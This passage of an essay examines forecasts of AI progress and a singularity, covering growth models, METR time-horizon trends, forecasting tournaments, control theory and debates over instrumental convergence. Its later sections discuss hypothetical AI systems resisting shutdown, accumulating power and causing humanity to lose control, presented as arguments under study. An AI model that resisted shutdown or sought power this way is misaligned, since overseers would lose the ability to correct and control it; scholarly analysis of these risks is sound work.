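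| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 41 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 30 months |

For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both an explosion within three years and research that gets slower with every step. They estimate about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop accelerates on its own, about 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and about 90 per cent if robots also build the chips.

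The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) that such growth would not last. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so chips kept improving only because companies put in far more effort. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

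The figures for chips also support the case for acceleration. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period. An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of performance, roughly what Davidson and colleagues report for hardware. Ideas did get harder to find, but the returns were still far above the level needed for acceleration. Progress stayed roughly exponential because the effort came from people and money, which did not multiply every time chips improved.

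Thorstad's more general point still holds. High returns in the past don't guarantee that r will stay above 1 for another thirty doublings, and growth reaches infinity only if r stays above 1 forever. Davidson and colleagues expect the returns on chips to fall as designs approach physical limits. Bottlenecks also limit speedups. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster. An AI system that could write code instantly would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

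Another of his arguments is weaker. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, including in chess and Go ratings. But under the Elo formula, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether intelligence has grown slowly or quickly also depends on how it is measured, and there is no agreed unit.

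Delays and physical limits would in any case stop the doubling time from shrinking to zero. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model took about three months in early 2025. In the example with a ratio of 0.7, the fifth doubling would already take less time than that. Training could get faster, and engineers can make some improvements without retraining, but both would still take some time. Davidson and colleagues also estimate that software could become about 10¹³ times more efficient before it reached its limits, which allows only about 43 doublings.

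Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He mentions a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even if Thorstad is right, a few fast doublings might be enough to produce a superintelligence before growth levelled off.

### The day after infinity

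The simple law gives absurd values for dates after t₀. With von Foerster's constants and an exponent of exactly 1, the population on 13 November 2027 is minus 179 billion. Demographers can still estimate the population of 2027 closely from births and deaths, because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. The infinity is a property of the equation, and it shows only that the equation must stop describing the population by t₀ at the latest.

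Vinge's remark about discarding old models fits a mathematical singularity well. But people who discard a model can often find a better one, though they can't infer what comes next from the old model's failure. The physicist Sergei Kapitza, for example, replaced the infinity in the population law with a curve that levels off, while Yakovenko's curve rises to a peak and falls. Both follow nearly the same hyperbola until a few decades before t₀, so Yakovenko could choose between them only because the data had started to bend away from it.

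Even the date of the infinity is a poor guide to when things will change. The population law stopped fitting the data decades before its t₀, and nothing special happened on that date. Very fast growth could still make forecasting harder, but that doesn't require an infinity in the equations. Growth that sped up a hundredfold and then stopped could have the same effect.

The equations also don't specify who is in charge. The law dN/dt = kN² could describe a population whether a government licensed every birth or nobody planned anything. The forecasts built on these laws assume that nobody will intervene to slow the growth, so they are not evidence that nobody could. Von Foerster and his colleagues projected what would happen without a "peoplo-stat" to control population, and Davidson and colleagues give their odds on the condition that regulation and other human bottlenecks do not interfere.

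## How well AI progress has been forecast

Since the 1950s, people have published forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and in recent years some forecasters have given probabilities for more precise questions. If prediction breaks down as greater-than-human intelligence approaches, these forecasts might show early signs of it. The direction of their errors matters as well as the size, because forecasters whose dates are always too late can learn to name earlier ones, but that correction doesn't help if their errors fall equally on both sides.

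### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts made 62 of the predictions, and journalists, other writers and amateurs made the remaining 33. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them were bound to be badly wrong.

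Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Among the predictions they examined, 34 per cent of those by experts and 39 per cent of those by non-experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival joke, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of it.

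Predictions that resemble failed ones may still be correct, since someone who says "twenty years" every year will eventually be right. But the comparison suggests that the experts had no better method than the amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala offer a good explanation, which is that people become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive in 1995 had to wait 25 years.

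Vinge's 1993 forecast of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 fits the pattern too. Armstrong's rule converts that range to a single date, 2017, which was 24 years ahead. Vinge was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and did better than Good, who had thought it more probable than not by 2000. As of December 2026, the window has four years left. A 25-year window is not very demanding, but events can still prove the forecast wrong.

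Armstrong and Sotala thought people forecast "grind" much better than "insight". Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, such as the regular improvement of computer chips. Insight depends on an idea nobody has had yet, and their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They warned that forecasts that extrapolate computing power treat AI progress as grind, often without arguing that no new ideas are needed.

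### A tournament with scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave forecasters more precise questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

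By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four questions about AI. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

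| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the difference between the probability and the result, so 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3 per cent scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and one of 8.6 per cent scores about 0.84, both far worse than a forecast of 50 per cent. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not independent failures.

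The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured. Assuming more progress than the forecasters predicted would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

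Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The institute points out that the questions favoured simple rules, because many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

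### The trend in time horizons

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds on half its attempts. It measures ability and is unrelated to a forecaster's prediction horizon.

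In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon of AI models had historically doubled about every 210 days, and about every 135 days during that year. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

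The March 2025 and November 2026 figures are about 611 days apart. A forecaster who started at one hour and used the historical doubling time of 210 days would have predicted 2^(611/210), or about 7.5 hours. Using the 2025 doubling time of 135 days, the forecast would have been 2^(611/135), or about 23 hours. The second forecast is close to the November 2026 figure, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. Exponential growth was a good guess, but the rate changed, and a forecast using the older rate would have been too low by a factor of almost four after 20 months.

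Individual forecasters have erred in both directions. Greenblatt thought it plausible that models would reach a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, which was too fast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40. Less than two months later, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

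The November figure of 27 hours lies well inside Cotra's January range. It isn't enough to tell which forecast was better, because the guess of 100 hours was for tasks like those in METR's earlier set. But it shows how hard it is to correct for past errors, since Cotra had underestimated progress before and corrected sharply, perhaps by too much.

Faster growth also makes the same uncertainty matter sooner. Suppose a forecaster thinks the doubling time could be anything from 7 to 10.5 months. After t months, the fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of

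2^(t/7 − t/10.5) = 2^(t/21).

If the doubling time is between 7 and 10.5 months, the fastest and slowest forecasts are a factor of four apart after 42 months. If progress speeds up so that the doubling time is between 3 and 4.5 months, they differ by a factor of 2^(t/9) after t months, which reaches four after only 18 months. The forecaster knows the rate just as well in percentage terms, but can predict less than half as far ahead with the same accuracy. So the record of faster doubling gives some support to the mildest version of the unpredictability claim, which says only that forecasts get worse.

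### What the trend measures

Time horizons are becoming harder to measure, which makes their trend less useful. In March 2026, METR's tasks included only 19 that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Estimates of past progress also change. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A forecast that matched the old measurements could therefore miss the new ones, even though the models had not changed.

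The growth rate of METR's time horizon seems more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would be multiplied or divided by 2.3. That error would also affect any forecast that depends on the horizon reaching a particular number of hours.

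Equal steps on the graph may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The speed of past progress between 2 and 30 minutes is thus a poor guide to the speed of progress on longer tasks.

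Cotra points out that a project that takes months usually consists of smaller jobs, unlike an hour of debugging, which several people couldn't usefully share. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour jobs might therefore be able to manage and complete much larger projects by splitting them up. If so, a steady trend in time horizons would lead to a sudden jump in what AI could do. Cotra thinks splitting projects up probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well takes an understanding of the whole.

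METR has also begun to test work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful. The best recent ones were "borderline above the bar", whereas the best a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but choosing a research direction is harder to train in this way.

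The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that this gap undermines the forecasts. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. For 1 September 2026, one extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. That is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

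Naam's figures give strong reason not to treat a benchmark as a measure of ordinary work, but they do not show that the benchmark trend failed. Forecasters can predict test results correctly and still be too optimistic about what will follow from them. Naam acknowledges that the comparison has an important gap, because Anthropic has not published comparable data and might be well ahead of both companies.

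### Milestones that came as a surprise

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. Within fourteen months, the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

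A rise like this can look like a break in the trend even if ability grows steadily. If we treat each problem as a chess opponent and apply the Elo formula, going from 5 to 97.6 per cent is a gain of about 1,155 points. A model that gained those points at a constant rate over 14 months would score 12 per cent after two months and 59 per cent after seven. Someone who extended the first two months in a straight line would have predicted about 54 per cent at the end. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the actual path may not have looked like this. But a forecaster can follow the underlying trend fairly well and still be surprised by when a model passes a particular test.

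Mathematical research changed even faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That was 16 times the previous record rate of four in a year, and more than the total from 1992 to 2025. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala used as an example of an insight that nobody could schedule.

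On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent were complete and another 27 per cent covered special cases. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the next few days. Tim Santens had regarded one result, known as quasi-Riemann, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

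These reactions are good evidence that the mathematicians were surprised, but poor evidence about forecasting skill, because they don't include probabilities written down beforehand. They also concern particular problems, whose solutions are harder to predict than a success rate. OpenAI's model solved around 9 per cent of the about 4,000 problems it was given. Someone who knew that rate could estimate how many of another thousand similar problems the model would solve, without knowing which. The rate is not a safe guide when the problems change, though, because OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent.

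### Forecasts that move every few months

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to take over AI research in 2027. The group now publishes regular revisions. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons.

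In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier. They also described two "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. The first is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that people disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. Lifland and his colleagues therefore began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

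Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means AI good enough that a company would prefer a research staff made up only of AIs to the best human researchers working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

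The main reason was METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their own model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

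This is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the bottom of that range AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. Much of the evidence was also open to several interpretations, and outsiders cannot check most of what METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Lifland and colleagues also tried several other methods, which gave median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But these methods use overlapping evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than if each had used separate data.

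The 2026 revisions and Cotra's all moved the dates earlier, and the tournament's forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Forecasters who know they usually have to move their dates earlier should do so before the next surprise. A good forecast should be as likely to move later as earlier, apart from small differences in how far it would move each way. The recent errors therefore look more like a correctable bias than a total failure of foresight. But earlier generations of forecasters expected AI too soon, and Naam thinks the AI Futures Project is making the same mistake.

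### Forecasts across earlier breaks

A singularity would be a much larger change than another year of AI progress, so long-range forecasts that spanned earlier technological breaks might be a better comparison. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little from it. Most of the forecasts were too vague to score. Few included probabilities and, unlike in the tournament, there was seldom a simple rule to compare them with.

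Holden Karnofsky (2022) was more optimistic in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, which discusses a review of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The reviewers judged roughly half of Asimov's predictions correct. How impressive that is depends on how difficult the predictions were, which is hard to judge fairly in hindsight. The three writers may also be atypical, since they are famous partly for writing about the future. The review is enough to show that people can sometimes predict technology decades ahead, but not enough to estimate how often a new forecast will be right.

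*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives an older example. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal production was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. AI did advance very quickly in 2025, but that does not confirm the law. Adams had no reason to think that ideas would grow as coal output did, and the infinity he predicted, like von Foerster's, did not occur.

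Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think that many forecasters today make a similar leap. They argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about history and philosophy, and that technical expertise cannot settle it. People disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead they can forecast technology, and whether its long-run growth follows a regular path. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, describing himself as "mildly depressed".

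This criticism applies much better to forecasts about society than to those about time horizons. Checking whether a model can complete an eight-hour programming task requires no philosophy of history, and extrapolating the trend worked well over a year or two. But a forecaster who goes from that trend to the transformation of society has to assume that benchmarks measure the right abilities, that the growth will last and that institutions will use what it produces, and the trend itself is not evidence for any of these assumptions.

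When nobody can fully explain a trend, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone somewhat differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. They thought Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would have survived most changes that left a market economy and avoided a great catastrophe. Hanson's sequence of ever faster economic modes did worse on this test, because it conflicted with many plausible accounts of why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did.

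Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. Fisher and Severini argue that belief that transformative AI is imminent pushes companies and countries to try to build it first. A forecast of this kind may bring its outcome closer, whereas von Foerster hoped that his would help prevent what it predicted.

### Why no score reaches past the threshold

All the scored forecasts described here concern events before superintelligence arrives. They can show that predicted dates were too late, that benchmark trends often continued, and that faster progress shortened some prediction horizons. To apply that record to what happens after that, we would have to assume that the same methods keep working, and people who claim that a singularity makes the future unpredictable reject that assumption.

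Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has so far been little help in deciding whose view of the distant future to adopt. The tournament's organisers compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction, and the correlations were all close to zero. People who did well on the short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than people who did badly.

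More questions will resolve in 2030, the last year of Vinge's window. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1 per cent and experts 9 per cent. The result will help show how well people forecast when such systems arrive, but not how well they forecast what the systems do afterwards.

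## Why control does not depend on prediction alone

Nobody can check a forecast about life after superintelligence until it arrives. People might still stay in control without such a forecast, because control often works by correcting errors after they appear. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, as long as it measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. According to *The Singapore Consensus*, control in engineering usually means achieving a desired outcome "even when faced with disturbances or uncertainties".

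### What control requires

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin and three colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. The definition applies to a single person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole. It also requires that achieving the goal is not a foregone conclusion. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will almost certainly get their wish, but they don't control the sunrise. So being able to predict that things will go well is not enough for control.

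Chin and colleagues identify four conditions for control. One is that people can set goals and revise them when circumstances change. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or cancel the trip, but one who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday.

Control also depends on sensing, deciding and acting, and it can fail at any of these steps. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the crew lost control. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software didn't classify her correctly or predict her path. In 1994, the steering column in Ayrton Senna's racing car broke, so he could no longer steer. Only the Uber crash involved a failure to predict what something outside the vehicle would do.

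The third condition is *requisite variety*, the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby's 1956 term for having enough different responses to meet the disturbances that arise. A boiler that is too small for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, however powerful the boiler. People must also be able to use the capacity they have. An army with plenty of troops can still lose a battle if it cannot move them to the right place in time.

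Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company's drivers have goals of their own, which matter to the company only when they conflict with delivering the parcels. Making the drivers' goals fit can reduce the variety of their responses, since a driver who must follow a fixed route cannot go round a closed road. The company may therefore control its deliveries better by letting drivers choose their own routes.

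Chin and colleagues say that people need a wide range of responses ready for events they cannot predict. Full foresight is not one of the four conditions, but control does require some prediction. They cite the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970, as showing that whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of what they are trying to control. People in control must have a fair idea of what their own actions will do, even if they cannot predict what else will happen.

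### Steering against coin flips

Imagine a boat in a straight channel, x metres to the right of the centre line. A negative x means that it is to the left. Each minute the helmsman moves the boat sideways by u metres, and a gust of wind then moves it by w metres. A fair coin decides whether w is +1 or −1. The boat's next position is

x(next) = x + u + w.

Even a superintelligence with no other information would guess only half of the gusts correctly. If the helmsman doesn't steer, u is always 0 and the gusts add up. The average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1, so the boat's average squared distance from the centre line grows by 1 every minute. If the boat starts on the line, this average is 100 after 100 minutes, and the typical distance (its square root) is 10 metres.

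Suppose the helmsman always steers back to the centre, so that u = −x. The x cancels out, leaving x(next) = w. The boat then finishes every minute exactly one metre from the centre line, on a side that nobody could have predicted. The helmsman only needs to see where the boat is and be able to move it a metre in either direction, without knowing anything about the next gust.

Steering also makes the boat's position more predictable. A forecast of where an unsteered boat will be gets vaguer every minute, but anyone who knows how the helmsman steers can predict that the boat will be within a metre of the centre line a year from now. Control always has this effect to some extent, because people who know they can reliably achieve a goal can predict that it will be achieved. If nothing could be known about the future, people might still be in control of it, but they could not know that they were.

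The helmsman still needs to know what the rudder does. If it were connected backwards, the same steering rule would push the boat away from the centre, and the equation would become x(next) = 2x + w. The average squared distance would grow from 1 to 5, 21 and 85, and the typical distance after ten minutes would be about 590 metres. The wind would be no harder to predict, but the helmsman would have the wrong model of the boat. A helmsman who was watching would soon notice and steer the other way, so feedback can sometimes correct the helmsman's model as well as the boat's position.

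### A point of no return that anyone can calculate

People can also lose control of something they can predict perfectly. Suppose that waterweed on a lake doubles in area every week, and that volunteers can then clear up to one hectare of it. If x is the area in hectares and u is the change that the volunteers make,

x(next) = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

While the weed covers more than half a hectare, their best option is to clear a full hectare each week, so that u = −1. If they start when it covers 1.5 hectares, it will cover 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2 hectares after a week, then 3, 5 and 9. If they start at 0.9 hectares, it will shrink to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and they can clear the rest the week after.

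The point of no return is exactly one hectare, where a week's growth equals the most that the volunteers can clear. When they clear all they can, x hectares become 2x − 1 a week later, so the distance from one hectare doubles from x − 1 to 2(x − 1). At 1.5 hectares they are half a hectare over, and the excess grows to 1, 2, 4 and 8 hectares over the next four weeks. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate this in advance, but past one hectare the calculation won't help the volunteers, just as a club player who foresees losing to Stockfish still loses.

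If the volunteers take a week off when the weed covers 0.9 hectares, it grows to 1.8. Even if they then work as hard as they can, it covers 2.6, 4.2 and 7.4 hectares over the next three weeks. A forecast would have been useful before the break, because it would have shown that they needed to keep working. The point of no return also depends on how much they can clear. If they could clear two hectares a week, that point would be two hectares, and they could get rid of 1.5 hectares of weed in two weeks.

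The steered boat is an exact version of the dog on the lead, which its owner can control but not predict, and the overgrown lake is like the tide, which people can predict but not control. These examples prove only that neither unpredictability nor loss of control implies the other. They are not evidence about AI, so anyone who thinks people will lose control of AI needs further reasons.

### The forecast behind the fear

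*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Some experts predict that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, either in a sudden takeover or as AI systems gradually replace people throughout the economy and politics. Others predict that whoever builds the first superintelligence will keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else. The rest expect AI to do much of the work people do now without fundamentally reshaping civilisation.

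The main argument for expecting to lose control is the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means. Stephen Omohundro made an early case for it in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its best-known formulation in 2012. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates it with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. That reason lasts only until the coffee arrives, but an agent with goals for the whole world and the distant future would have reason to survive much longer and acquire far more resources.

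Instrumental convergence is a forecast about minds whose final goals are unknown, so it contradicts the strongest unpredictability claim. It is compatible with the milder claims, because we could be unable to predict how a superintelligence would gain power but still be fairly sure that it would try.

If we knew nothing about what a superintelligence would do, we could not rule out either that it would take control or that it would obey us forever. This ignorance would be a reason for caution only if we added another claim, such as that people could never recover from losing control. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what happens after the threshold.

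### What the theorem about power proves

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. By this definition, having more options gives an agent more power, whatever it turns out to want. For example, if the value of each outcome to an agent is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible outcome can expect a value of 1/2. If it can choose the better of two outcomes, it can expect 2/3, and with the best of three, 3/4.

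A small example shows how their theorem applies to shutdown. An agent can either shut down, which is one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose between two others. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them, and entering the room is best in the other four. The general theorem compares two choices that lead to separate sets of possible futures. If one set contains a copy of everything in the other, at least as many rearrangements of the values favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

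Turner and colleagues went on to conjecture that agents who care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorem but argues that neither it nor the conjecture supports a forecast of catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal realisation.* Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
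- *Goal pursuit.* Many intelligent agents would actually seek power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* They would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Only the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit would justify predicting a disaster, and it doesn't follow from the other claims. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

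He then shows that the same counting argument can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight outcomes and the room still has two, the best of the ten is in Dreamland under 80 per cent of the possible arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep, and the danger would be easy to remove. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same must also accept that the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what agents will choose, including in the original case where shutdown was only one outcome.

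Thorstad's other main objection is that training does not produce values at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, so most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour a crime, yet it isn't luck that decent people help her. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that taking power from humans might reduce an agent's options, because there would be fewer other agents to deal with.

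These objections show that the theorem does not prove catastrophe, but they do not show that advanced AI will have good values. Thorstad thinks modern systems understand human morality well enough to make extreme errors less likely. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. That is evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable agent would do while pursuing a goal on its own for months. The comparison with bank robbery is also limited, because it relies on scruples that most people have and that an AI might lack.

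If Thorstad is right, the fact that an AI system has goals does not by itself show that people will lose control. We also need to know what values its training gave it and how strongly it holds them. The case for loss of control would then be even harder to combine with the view that such systems are unknowable.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between Turner's and Thorstad's. He concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal contains some truth but may have "limited predictive utility". We often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, whether a key to the library is more useful than a key to the workshop depends on what its owner wants to do, but a master key that opens both is better than either for any purpose. Similarly, Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more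 predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

This is the opposite of Vinge's opaque wall, because one important forecast would become more reliable as AI became more powerful. Unfortunately, it would be most reliable for the agents that people would find hardest to correct.

### Losing control without a singularity

People could also lose control slowly, without a sudden jump in what AI can do or any AI system trying to seize power. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen as AI replaces human labour and decision-making. Economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work. A state that gets most of its money from taxing AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. AI would also give that state more influence over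 culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise against it.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another until humanity had permanently lost its influence. They argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

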